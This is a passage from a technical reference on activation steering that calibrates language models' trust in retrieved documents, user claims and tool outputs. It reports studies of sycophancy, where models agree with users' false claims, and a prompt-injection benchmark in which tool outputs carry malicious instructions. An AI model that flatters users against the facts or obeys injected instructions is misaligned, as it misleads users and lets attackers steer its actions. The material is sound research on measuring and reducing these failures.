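| | Loss at p = 0.5 | Loss at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
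| **Unsteered** | 0.206 | 0.120 |
| **Steered** | 0.175 | 0.195 |

The same vector at the same strength cuts the loss by 15% when half of the documents are right, but raises it by 62% when nine in ten are right. It lowers the acceptance rate by 16.3 percentage points for wrong documents and by 10.1 points for right ones. If both kinds of error count equally, steering therefore reduces the loss only when fewer than 62% of the documents are right. If accepting a wrong document is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be for drug doses, that threshold rises to 83%.

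At p = 0.9 and equal costs, this model needs a positive α. Its unsteered loss of 0.120 is even higher than the 0.10 it would incur by accepting every document. Adding costs to the earlier formula for the best threshold gives

c* = ln[(1 − p)C₂ / (pC₁)] / d′

With a d′ of 1.77 and equal costs, c* is 0 at p = 0.5 and −1.24 at p = 0.9. The model's c of −0.40 lies between them, so the model is too credulous at p = 0.5 and too skeptical at p = 0.9. If steering could move c to −1.24 without changing d′, the loss at p = 0.9 would fall to 0.079. A model with the same d′ but a c of +0.40 would need a positive α in both settings.

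The formula ignores replies that match neither answer. Claude Opus gave a third answer in 10.2% of the conflicts where it had been right. Counting those replies as failures raises its unsteered loss at p = 0.5 from 0.206 to 0.257. Strong steering can lower F just by producing more third answers, so a developer should add them to F when comparing strengths.

Steering can also reduce accuracy on prompts without a conflict. On questions without a passage, Lou and colleagues' vectors lowered accuracy by 2 to 19 points across four datasets when they steered the model toward its own knowledge, and by 8 to 15 points when they steered it toward the context. If one prompt in ten contains a conflict, the example's gain of 0.031 per conflict averages only 0.003 per prompt, and a loss of about a third of a point on the other prompts would cancel it. A system can avoid some of this damage by steering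 only when a document is present, but steering could still do harm when the document agrees with the model.

### Does a constant vector improve discrimination?

The log-odds account by Bigelow and colleagues implies that adding a constant vector shifts the lean without changing discrimination, so H and F rise or fall together. A real model may deviate from this because the layers after the edit are nonlinear, so adding the same vector could affect right and wrong documents differently.

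A strength sweep on a two-sided test can check this. Each α yields a pair of rates, F and H. If steering changes only the lean, the pairs lie on one curve. If it improves discrimination, they rise above that curve because the model accepts more correct documents at the same F. For a model with a d′ of 1.77, an F of 0.15 corresponds to an H of 0.77. The invented steered point above has an H of 0.80, which implies that d′ rises slightly to 1.88, but a test with 200 items per cell could not detect that improvement.

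A model's d′ can also rise without the model getting better at separating positive cases from negative ones. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to imitate a steered copy of itself, then tested it on QuestBench, where the model judges whether a problem contains enough information to solve. Its d′ rose by 0.72, but its AUC fell by 0.012. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and it does not depend on any threshold. The score distributions for positive and negative cases had unequal spreads, so moving the threshold changed d′. To compute AUC for document trust, a suitable score would be the log-probability of the document's answer minus that of the model's own answer.

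#### Evidence from steering experiments

Dong and colleagues also steered two Qwen3.5 models on questions about whether to use a tool. They chose the vector and strength on half of the questions and tested on the rest. The lean c moved from +0.75 to +0.42 in the 9B model and from +0.57 to +0.39 in the 27B model, while d′ changed by only −0.02 in the 9B model and +0.03 in the 27B model.

Steering can also improve the headline score while reducing discrimination. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model along a fear direction as it rated hazards. The model's criterion c moved from +1.35 to −0.16, and its discrimination d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. Its macro-F1, an average score across the rating categories, still rose by 0.174, because the unsteered model rarely gave the rating "Red", which was correct for 37 of the 65 test cases. Based on the signal detection formulas, its error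 rate on the Red decision fell from about 42% to 30%. If only a tenth of the cases had been Red, the same change would have raised the error rate from about 9% to 35%.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, looked for similar damage in Llama 3 8B. A simulated user stated one side of a topic in one conversation and the opposite side in another. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, steering against agreement cut its agreement by 89%. On settled facts, the unsteered model already agreed with fewer than 6% of false claims, so steering could improve very little. It also cut agreement with true claims, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. For those facts, steering increased the expected loss at any realistic p.

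*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found no such damage from vectors that make a Qwen model behave like a skeptic or a judge. The steered model gave the correct fact for all eight true claims and all eight false ones. This is weak evidence, because with zero errors in eight trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate extends to 32%. The unsteered model also answered all 16 correctly, so the test could not have shown an improvement.

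In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that a constant vector can do more than shift a model's overall tendency to agree. For Qwen3 30B, they extracted one direction for agreeing with users' false claims and another for agreeing with true ones. The directions were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). Adding the false-agreement direction made the model accept more false claims, with little effect on true ones. Subtracting the true-agreement direction made it reject more true claims, with little effect on its response to false ones.

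Both changes made the model worse. Vennemeyer and colleagues used only facts that the model knew, and without steering it already accepted the true claims and rejected nearly all the false ones, so there was little room for improvement. The true claims also matched the model's own answers, so accepting them did not correct anything. More convincing evidence would come from steering a model that makes both errors and finding that F falls while H holds steady on questions the model gets wrong unaided.

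### A sweep with proxy models: CSKS

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, control reliance on context without touching the large model's activations. Their method, CSKS, fine-tunes two small models, one to follow the context and the other to keep its own answer. At each token it adds the difference between their output scores to those of the large model:

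scores = large model + α × (context follower − context resister)

A positive α means more reliance on context, as in the rest of this reference. The method needs only output probabilities, and it worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo through an API that exposed only the top five tokens. Models with 3 billion parameters steered a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model about as well as ones with 7 billion.

The added difference depends on the prompt, so CSKS could in principle improve discrimination, but its main test cannot show this. Wang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, supplied a false answer to each, and scored the model as correct when it gave that false answer. Their "sensitivity score" therefore rises as the model accepts more falsehoods. At α = −2 on MuSiQue questions, the score fell by 15.9 points for Llama 3 70B and 32.8 for Qwen2.5 72B.

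The published results allow a partial check because some of the false answers are plausible (the capital of Afghanistan is Kandahar) and others are absurd (it is Michael Jackson). The table shows the percentage of each kind that the models accepted before and after steering with a positive α. The last column, calculated from these rates, is the difference between their z values, which works like d′ for telling plausible claims from absurd ones.

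| Model and questions | Plausible falsehoods | Absurd falsehoods | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, MuSiQue | 64.9 → 78.1 | 20.2 → 60.4 | 1.22 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B, PopQA | 52.0 → 69.8 | 23.6 → 65.5 | 0.77 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MuSiQue | 69.9 → 94.9 | 23.7 → 85.1 | 1.24 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, PopQA | 66.2 → 93.8 | 28.6 → 90.4 | 0.98 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MuSiQue | 85.1 → 93.6 | 40.4 → 70.9 | 1.28 → 0.98 |
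| Gemma 2 27B, PopQA | 82.8 → 89.0 | 52.4 → 70.7 | 0.89 → 0.68 |

The separation fell in all six cases, whereas it would have stayed about the same if CSKS had changed only the lean. The steered models accepted more falsehoods and also became worse at singling out the absurd ones. The training data may be partly responsible. Wang and colleagues trained the context follower to accept the wrong option least related to the right answer, and the context resister to reject the wrong option most closely related to it. The difference between the two may therefore push hardest toward absurd answers.

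Large strengths also reduced general ability. On part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B scored 86.5% unsteered, 85.0% at α = −2 and 83.1% at α = +2. On questions that combine facts from several sources, its exact-match score fell from 54.5% unsteered to 48.0% at α = −2 and 46.6% at α = +2. At strengths of ±0.7, the losses on both tests were about one point or less.

### Steering different models in different directions

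No published experiment appears to have steered credulous models to trust documents less and skeptical models to trust them more, then measured both over-trust and under-trust. Dong and colleagues came closest, in their work on when a model should act, for instance by calling a software tool. Their results show why the direction of steering matters. On one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often wrongly.

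Dong and colleagues first steered five models toward acting on five benchmarks, whatever their initial lean. They then chose the sign and strength separately for each model and benchmark, using 50 labelled examples. The rule has three parts:

- Discard any strength that changes d′ by more than a quarter.
- Steer toward acting if the unsteered c is positive and away from it if c is negative, but do nothing if c is smaller than its margin of error.
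- Among the remaining strengths, use the one that brings c closest to zero, or do nothing if none does.

They tested the choice on the remaining examples and repeated the process over 20 random splits. The table shows the number of model-benchmark pairs by change in balanced accuracy.

| | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steer toward acting | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Choose sign and strength from 50 examples | 5 | 19 | 1 |

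Most of the benefit came from avoiding harm. The five improvements ranged from 2 to 11 points, and using 100 labelled examples raised the number of improvements to eight. Fifty examples were enough to find the sign when the lean was clear. The rule did not steer in the wrong direction in any split when c, measured on the full benchmark, was at least 0.3 from zero.

The one failure was a Mistral model whose c moved the right way but whose d′ fell by 17%, which the rule allowed. A stricter limit on the drop in d′ might have prevented this failure. On the 20 combinations where the model answers with a fixed token such as "Yes", adding a constant to that token's score worked about as well as steering. This supports the view that the vector mainly shifted the lean, since a constant contains no information about the question.

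Their experiment with models trained to imitate steered copies of themselves shows the same pattern in more cases. All four models had learned to act more readily. Balanced accuracy rose in all 10 combinations where the original model had been too reluctant to act, and fell in 12 of the 13 where it had been too ready, although some of those falls were within the margin of error.

A version for document trust would replace "act" with "accept the document" and aim for c* instead of zero. Balanced accuracy weights both errors equally, but one may matter more in a deployed system.

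### Tuning the strength

A developer cannot tell from a steering vector's size how strongly to apply it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how well steering worked and how far apart the positive and negative examples were in activation space. The developer has to try a range of strengths, and the result depends on how they count broken replies.

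In Lou and colleagues' sweep for Llama on MacNoise, which strength looks best depends on how the rates are calculated. The third column rests on the earlier assumption that the paper's rates are shares of valid replies, and the last column divides by all 1,047 questions instead. Rows with a negative α count replies that give the model's own answer, and rows with a positive α count replies that give the passage's answer.

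| α | Valid replies | Intended answer, % of valid | Intended answer, % of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own answer) | 1,047 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| −1.2 | 849 | 71.1 | 57.7 |
| −1.4 | 795 | 72.1 | 54.7 |
| −1.6 | 749 | 72.4 | 51.8 |
| −2.0 | 159 | 62.3 | 9.5 |
| 0 (passage's answer) | 1,047 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| +1.0 | 855 | 42.2 | 34.5 |
| +1.2 | 796 | 43.1 | 32.8 |
| +1.4 | 706 | 43.8 | 29.5 |
| +1.6 | 147 | 21.1 | 3.0 |

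The paper's chosen strengths, −1.6 and +1.4, have the highest rates among valid replies. When every question is counted, −1.2 and +1.0 do better, and since these are the weakest nonzero settings in the table, even weaker ones might improve on them. A strength of +1.4 is also risky because the model nearly stops producing valid replies at +1.6.

The following procedure takes these problems into account.

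1. **Set the target.** Compare c with c* as in the earlier diagnosis, but include the two costs. Try negative strengths if the model is too credulous and positive ones if it is too skeptical. If the difference is within the margin of error, leave the model alone.

2. **Split the data three ways.** Use the same split as for the extraction, and keep all versions of a question in the same part. Reusing examples can make a weak effect look real. When Dong and colleagues chose the strength on half of their examples and measured it on the other half, the effect held up for four of five models but disappeared for phi-4, where it had been smallest.

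3. **Put both kinds of conflict in the validation set.** *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* scores steering only on questions where the model had ignored the passage, and counts adopting the passage's altered answer as success. With that score alone, a stronger push toward the context looks better until the replies break down. The paper checks side effects separately, on examples without a conflict. Include such examples too, along with a general test of ability.

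4. **Sweep α in small steps.** Start from zero and record H, F, third answers, invalid replies and the general score at each strength. Include a few strengths of the opposite sign, to check that the vector works as expected.

5. **Discard damaging strengths.** Count broken replies as failures. Stop at least one step before valid replies or general ability fall sharply, and reject any strength that clearly lowers d′.

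6. **Choose the lowest loss, but prefer zero in a near-tie.** Small differences need a lot of data. In the worked example, steering saves 0.031 per conflict at p = 0.5. With 200 items in each conflict cell, the standard error of that saving is about 0.017, even if steering only turns acceptances into rejections. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 470 items per cell. Fifty examples may be enough to find the sign, but not to choose between neighbouring strengths.

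7. **Test the chosen α once on the final part, and calculate the loss over a range of p.** With fixed H and F, the loss is a straight line in p, so the steered and unsteered lines cross at most once. If the plausible values of p fall on both sides of the crossing point, a fixed α is a gamble. Either estimate p more precisely or let the strength vary from case to case.

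## Steering trust in what users say

A strength sweep requires questions with known answers, but a model has no way to know whether much of what users say is true. Only the user knows whether a backup finished or a client signed off. In October 2026, Lasnier and colleagues published TrustMI, a method for steering how readily a model acts on such claims. Acting on them is trusting the user, in the sense introduced earlier.

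### The training conversations

The conversations follow a 1995 theory of trust in organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which names three grounds for trusting someone. Lasnier and colleagues devised three kinds of scenario for each:

- **Ability** is competence in the matter at hand. The user claims a profession, reports completing a safety step, or supplies material that the model can't check, such as part of an error log.
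- **Benevolence** is meaning well towards the people affected. The user gives one side of a dispute with a neighbour, plans to risk their own savings, or asks for a text that they will send unchanged.
- **Integrity** is keeping to acceptable principles, which the scenarios test through consistency. The user's story changes between messages, the user overrules an objection from the assistant, or something they said earlier has turned out to be wrong.

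Claude Opus 5 turned these scenarios into 2,000 conversations, each with two alternative final replies. In one, a user wants to overwrite the shared copy of a software project and says they have told the other volunteers to delete their own copies. The trusting reply gives a command that overwrites the project unconditionally, while the distrusting reply gives a variant that stops if anyone else has added work in the meantime. Both replies help with the request, so the vector should not simply represent refusal.

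Claude Opus 5 also screened the pairs, and the researchers checked 60 by hand, agreeing with its choice of the trusting reply 88% of the time. Some pairs differ in more than trust, however. In another example, a user wants a reference letter that calls someone a natural leader who handled money honestly. The distrusting reply offers to write about his gardening skills and his experience with the funds, leaving out the praise the user asked for. A vector trained on such pairs may partly capture how fully a reply follows the request.

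### Bi-directional preference optimisation

A difference of means describes how activations differ between two groups, which may not be the change that best alters behaviour. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which trains a vector directly on its effect on the model's output. For one pair of replies, the loss is

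loss = −log σ(dβ × [log(π_d(r_T)/π₀(r_T)) − log(π_d(r_D)/π₀(r_D))])

Here r_T is the trusting reply, r_D is the distrusting one, and d is +1 or −1, chosen at random. π_d is the probability of a reply after adding d times the vector to the activations, and π₀ is its probability without steering. The constant β is 0.5 in TrustMI, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average loss by adjusting the vector, without changing the model's weights.

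When d is +1, the loss falls if adding the vector makes the trusting reply more likely relative to the distrusting one, and when d is −1, it falls if subtracting the vector does the opposite. The same vector therefore has to work in both directions. Suppose adding it triples the probability of the trusting reply and halves that of the distrusting one. The bracket is then log 6, or 1.79, and the loss is 0.34, compared with 0.69 for a vector that has no effect.

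Lasnier and colleagues trained one vector per layer, all at once, on 1,800 of the conversations. They made one set of vectors to add to the user's last message and another to add to the reply as the model writes it. The basic loss can fall even when both replies become less likely, as long as the distrusting reply's probability drops more, so for most sets they added a term that rewards making the trusting reply more likely.

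Steering at every layer had a much stronger effect than steering at one. On a benchmark of harmful actions by AI agents, steering every layer with α = −2 cut Qwen3.5-9B's harmful action rate from 21.0% to 1.7%, while a single vector at layer 13 cut it only to 14.7%.

### What the steering changed

For the 200 remaining conversations, a separate judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, picked the more trusting reply from each pair of steered and unsteered replies. All six models tested, from the Qwen3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 families, became more trusting with positive α and less trusting with negative α. The judge agreed with humans on 78% of a sample of 60 comparisons, which is enough to establish the direction of the effect but not to detect small differences between models.

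The vectors for user messages and for replies had similar effects but pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities between −0.06 and +0.17. This is evidence against a single "trust direction" that controls the behaviour wherever a researcher intervenes.

Lasnier and colleagues next tested the models as agents that use software tools, adding the user-message vectors to every user message and tool output. In the AgentDojo benchmark, some tool outputs contain malicious instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the models' scores on harmless multi-step tasks from a second benchmark, AgentHarm.

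| Model | Attack success at α = 0, −1, −2 | Harmless-task score at α = 0, −1, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.3, 7.6, 1.1 | 68.6, 64.2, 54.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 33.6, 20.8, 7.1 | 74.8, 73.9, 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2, 0.8, 0.3 | 48.7, 47.6, 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.0, 4.1, 1.6 | 44.8, 41.4, 35.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 30.3, 18.4, 7.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 11.4, 7.3, 2.2 | 41.7, 34.8, 23.9 |

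Lowering trust reduced attack success on every model, but the drop in performance on harmless tasks varied widely. At α = −2, Qwen3.5 27B scored 4.5 points lower on harmless tasks, while its attack success rate fell by 26.5 points. Olmo 3 7B scored 23 points lower on harmless tasks, although attacks on it had succeeded less than 1% of the time before steering.

The protection came from steering the tool outputs. When Lasnier and colleagues steered only the user's messages, attack success did not fall, and for Qwen3.5 9B at α = −2 it rose from 14.3% to 21.2%. They suggest that a model relying less on the user may rely more on the tool output containing the attack, much as post-training can shift reliance between users and documents. The result also means a developer could set trust separately for each source, for instance high for a verified user and low for web pages.

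Average scores on four tests of general ability stayed within 2.7 points of the unsteered models for α between −1 and 1, but some losses on individual tests were larger. On a set of hard reasoning problems, Qwen3.5 9B fell from 22.6% to 18.1% at α = −1 and to 13.3% at α = −2. Reasoning before acting may limit the damage. At α = −2, the same model lost 5.0 points on the harmless agent tasks with thinking switched on, compared with 14.6 with it off. Raising trust also made most of the models comply more often with harmful requests, so a deployed system should restrict who can change α.

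These vectors could simply be refusal or sycophancy vectors. Lasnier and colleagues argue against this partly because their vectors are nearly orthogonal to standard refusal and sycophancy directions. Near-orthogonality is weak evidence, since their two sets of vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other yet have much the same effect. Their behavioural comparison is more convincing. Steering with the sycophancy direction changed most safety scores by less than 5 points, and steering with the refusal direction badly damaged performance on harmless tasks.

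### The level of trust is not calibration

The main limitation of TrustMI is that its training pairs do not record whether the user's claim was true. In one conversation, the assistant gives a tightening torque of 13 Nm for some bolts in a 2018 Camry, and the user replies that the manufacturer has sent an update saying 18 Nm. The trusting reply tells the user to use 18 Nm, while the distrusting reply says to use it only if the updated sheet confirms it. Which reply is better depends on whether the update exists, which the data do not record. Training with a positive sign favours the trusting reply whether or not the update exists, and the judge only decides which reply is more trusting. The study therefore shows control over the level of trust, but not calibration.

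AgentDojo comes closest to a two-sided test, because tool outputs contain both data the agent needs and instructions it should ignore. Steering Qwen3.5 9B with α = −2 prevented more than 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the model's success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 67.7% to 58.0%. So steering reduced compliance with malicious instructions far more than it reduced ordinary use of the data. But this doesn't show that the steered model would be better at spotting false information, because an instruction in the middle of a bank statement looks out of place in a way that a wrong figure does not.

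A test of calibration would need facts that the tester controls. In a simulated computer, for instance, the backup could succeed in some runs and fail in others, while the user always reports success. If p is the probability that the report is true, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × cost of acting on a false report > cost of checking

If losing the disk is 100 times as bad as having to run a check, the model should check unless p is above 99%. The tester could vary p through clues in the conversation, such as an earlier mistake by the user, and see whether the model checks more often when p is lower. BiPO could also use such data, with the trusting reply as the target when the report is true and the distrusting reply as the target when it is false. This would reward distinguishing true reports from false ones rather than a general shift toward trust or distrust.

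### Sycophancy vectors and role vectors

Researchers were steering models away from agreement with users well before TrustMI. In the summer of 2023, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* used 5,000 pairs of texts in which a user states an opinion and the answer either agrees or disagrees. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between the agreeing and disagreeing texts at a late layer of Llama 2 7B. Subtracting it improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model answered "China" with the vector added, but said that nobody knows for sure when the vector was subtracted.

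Readers of that post raised two concerns that still apply. One asked whether subtracting the vector makes the model contrarian. Another suggested that the vector changes how much the model uses the earlier conversation. The author thought this unlikely because the vector was associated with words such as "agree" and "sycophancy". But Shapira and colleagues found a link between deference to users and the use of context in general, which makes the second concern more plausible.

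A steering vector may reduce sycophancy without being built from sycophancy data. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested vectors from a published library of roles. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and its activations as an ordinary assistant. On philosophy questions where the user had stated a view, the vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) lowered the log-odds of the user's preferred answer. Their average effect was 68% as large as that of a purpose-built sycophancy vector on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as large on Qwen 3 32B.

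The results differ when measured by how many answers changed. The purpose-built vector lowered the rate of agreement by 8.9 percentage points on Gemma and 20.9 on Qwen. The three role vectors lowered it by an average of 9.2 and 13.0 points, matching the purpose-built vector on Gemma but having only 62% of its effect on Qwen. The Judge vector shifted Qwen's log-odds by 1.70 but its rate of agreement by only 4.4 points. Ten random vectors of the same strength also lowered Qwen's log-odds, by an average of 0.76 compared with 1.93 for the roles, so a sizeable part of the effect on Qwen may be unrelated to the roles.

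A role's name also does not reliably predict which sign of α will raise or lower agreement. Steering toward Scientist or Contrarian reduced agreement on Gemma, but on Qwen, steering away from them reduced it. Roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator did not reliably increase agreement on either model. Because the philosophy questions have no settled answers, less agreement with the user does not mean the model made fewer errors.

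### Users who doubt settled science

Reducing agreement only helps a model that agrees too much. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models on questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, with users who were neutral, concerned or skeptical. In single exchanges about climate, no model retreated from the scientific consensus when the user was skeptical. Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the consensus, Qwen2.5 7B used somewhat more, and Mistral 7B hardly changed. A negative α was therefore unnecessary for these questions.

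When users doubted vaccines, Llama's rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker, though they had become stronger when users doubted climate science. Over five increasingly skeptical turns about climate, Llama rebutted myths more firmly but stated facts less firmly. This multi-turn test used few items, so the size of these changes is uncertain. The results still suggest that a steering sign chosen from single exchanges on one topic could be wrong for other topics or longer conversations.

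Cheon also looked for an explanation in the models' activations, using a linear probe to distinguish strongly skeptical prompts from neutral ones. The probe was 100% accurate in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% accurate in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral looked robust because it largely failed to represent the user's skepticism. This would explain why it did react once the skepticism had built up over several turns. However, a probe can't show whether a model uses the information it detects. Cheon tried to test this in Llama by copying activations from neutral runs into skeptical ones, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.39).

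All of the skeptical users in the test were wrong, so it does not measure how the models would treat a skeptic who was right.

### Rejecting correct corrections

Reducing a model's agreement with users may also make it reject correct corrections, but only questions that the model first gets wrong can test this. TrustMI has no such questions, and the tests of true and false claims described earlier (by Buchan, by Vennemeyer and colleagues, and in *Playing Devil's Advocate*) had few or none.

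Most of the studies that checked steering for harmful side effects found one. In *Room to Reconsider*, a user questioned every answer without giving a reason. Steering Qwen3-4B toward keeping its answers cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. About 66% of the model's initial answers are usually right, so steering would save about four right answers per hundred questions and lose about four corrections. This fits the paper's finding that accuracy did not change.

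In that steering test, the model had to answer the challenge immediately. When the same model could reply in up to 1,024 tokens without steering, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. The two behaviours also seemed less closely linked in the activations when the model could finish its reasoning. Steering might therefore be more selective with long replies, but the paper did not test this on Qwen3-4B.

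In the two-sided test by Shapira and colleagues, prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy made models accept fewer claims from users, but also fewer from sources described as reliable. Across the interventions, the correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for frontier models, which the researchers tested only with prompts, and 0.90 for open models.

The researchers then tested whether sycophancy and trust in reliable sources have a shared cause. Using only examples of sycophancy, they chose 1,000 weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and set them to zero. General ability hardly changed, but the models accepted fewer correct answers from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the selection with reliable sources in place of users, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new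 examples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all of them.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found a similar overlap in steering directions. The direction for yielding to pressure and the direction for updating on evidence typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.6, so subtracting one unit of the yielding direction also moves the activations 0.6 units backwards along the updating direction. Removing the shared component leaves a vector 80% as long. Across 36 settings on four models, 10 improved updating without increasing yielding after this change, up from 5. Most settings still failed, and the reported gains of a few points come from the best setting for each model, so they probably overstate what a developer would get.

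In the same study, all four unmodified models corrected themselves less often on average when evidence was presented as the user's own claim instead of as a reference note. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9%. Steering that further reduces trust in users would widen this gap.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports the most direct test. A simulated user tentatively suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which teaches them to reason adaptively under uncertainty, accepted 64.8% to 79.6% and still resisted wrong suggestions.

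Training on examples of both misleading and correct feedback can also improve how models respond to each. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) fine-tuned audio language models on a mix of 5,000 such examples. The models then gave way to misleading feedback less often and accepted correct feedback more often.

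## Steering only when the evidence calls for it

With a gate, the steering strength varies from prompt to prompt:

h ← h + α(x)v

Here x is the prompt, and α(x) depends on a signal about this question and source. If a gate applies a negative α to wrong documents more often than to right ones, the acceptance rate for wrong documents (F) can fall with little change in the rate for right ones (H). This improves discrimination without changing the vector.

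A model's activations can contain information that a constant vector doesn't use. Buchan found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupy distinct regions of activation space, even though the steering direction projects equally onto both.

A gate can use several kinds of signal:

- **The model's own chance of being right.** A probe can estimate this from the activations, or a developer can ask the question several times and see how often the answer changes.
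- **The credibility of the source.** This could be a score for each document, or a fixed setting for each type of source, as Lasnier and colleagues suggest for users and tools.
- **Conflict or pressure.** Zhao and colleagues found that a model's middle layers register a conflict between the context and its own knowledge.

Detecting a conflict is not enough to choose the sign of α. Pham and Tran prove that a disagreement measure that treats both sides alike cannot show which side is right. They tested this on AdaCAD, a decoding method that favours the context more strongly the more it changes the model's word probabilities. When the context was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.375 on questions the model could answer unaided and 0.367 on the others. In the first group, the model answered 70% of questions wrongly with AdaCAD and 20% with ordinary prompting, which led it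 to abstain more often.

### How accurate a gate must be

In the earlier example based on Claude Opus, which used invented steered rates, steering with a negative α lowered H by 10.1 points and F by 16.3. Suppose a gate applies this α only to documents it classifies as wrong. The gate is equally accurate on right and wrong documents, and its mistakes are unrelated to which documents the model would accept.

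A gate with 80% accuracy steers on 80% of the wrong documents, so F falls by 0.8 × 16.3, or 13.0 points. It also steers on 20% of the right documents, so H falls by 0.2 × 10.1, or 2.0 points. The last two columns give the expected loss when both kinds of error are weighted equally, where p is again the share of conflicts in which the document is right.

| | H | F | Loss at p = 0.5 | Loss at p = 0.9 |
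|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 90.1% | 31.3% | 0.206 | 0.120 |
| **Constant vector** | 80.0% | 15.0% | 0.175 | 0.195 |
| **Gate, 60% accurate** | 86.1% | 21.5% | 0.177 | 0.147 |
| **Gate, 80% accurate** | 88.1% | 18.3% | 0.151 | 0.126 |

At p = 0.5, the 80% gate beats the constant vector, but the 60% gate does slightly worse because it fails to steer the model on too many wrong documents. A gate needs about 62% accuracy to match the constant vector. At p = 0.9, both gates beat the constant vector, but neither does better than no steering. A gate would need about 85% accuracy to do that, because right documents are so common that false alarms cause most of the harm.

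Papers usually report a gate's AUC instead of its accuracy. If the gate's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, and the threshold makes both kinds of mistake equally common, an AUC of 0.71 corresponds to an accuracy of 65%, 0.80 to 72% and 0.94 to 86%.

A gate should also perform better than one that fires equally often but at random. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from redundant doubt, and used a probe to pause the steering when a useful check seemed about to start. With this gate, the model reached 86.75% accuracy and used 20.1% fewer tokens. Random pauses did better on both measures, with 87.75% accuracy and 29.5% fewer tokens.

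Gates have done better at the easier task of not applying a vector to unrelated prompts. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), a constant vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on TruthfulQA from 43.0% to 61.0%, but cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 48.7% to 15.8%. A gate that compared each prompt's activations with those of reference examples kept most of the TruthfulQA gain (58.6%) and restored the GSM8K score (48.9%).

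### Credibility scores: CrAM

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces a model's attention to documents with low credibility scores by changing the attention heads directly instead of adding a vector.

1. Score each retrieved document for credibility.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Give every token outside the documents a score of 1.
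3. In selected attention heads, multiply the attention paid to each token by its score, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

To select the heads, they took 100 questions with a false document in the prompt and made one head at a time ignore the document. They ranked the heads by how much this lowered the probability of the false answer, and used another 100 questions to decide how many heads to change. Selecting heads mattered because changing every head in Llama 3 8B cut its score on Natural Questions from 36.9% to 22.4%.

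In the test, each model received four Wikipedia passages and one false news article written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B's answer exactly matched the reference answer.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| **No documents** | 20.6% | 55.7% |
| **Four Wikipedia passages** | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| **Four passages and a false article** | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| **Same, with GPT-3.5's scores in the prompt** | 24.2% | 49.5% |
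| **Same, excluding low-scoring documents** | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| **CrAM with GPT-3.5's scores** | 30.7% | 62.2% |
| **CrAM with perfect scores** | 36.9% | 64.4% |

Perfect scores identify the false article, so the system could delete it and get the results in the second row. CrAM did better than this on Natural Questions, probably because some false articles mentioned the right answer in order to deny it. In the preprint version of *CrAM* (2024), the researchers replaced the right answers in those articles with "xxx", and the method then scored 33.8% and 63.7%, about the same as with the four Wikipedia passages alone.

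The results with GPT-3.5's scores are therefore more informative. With these scores, CrAM outperformed excluding low-scoring documents in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Reducing attention to a document in selected heads is less drastic than deleting it, so a scoring mistake probably does less harm.

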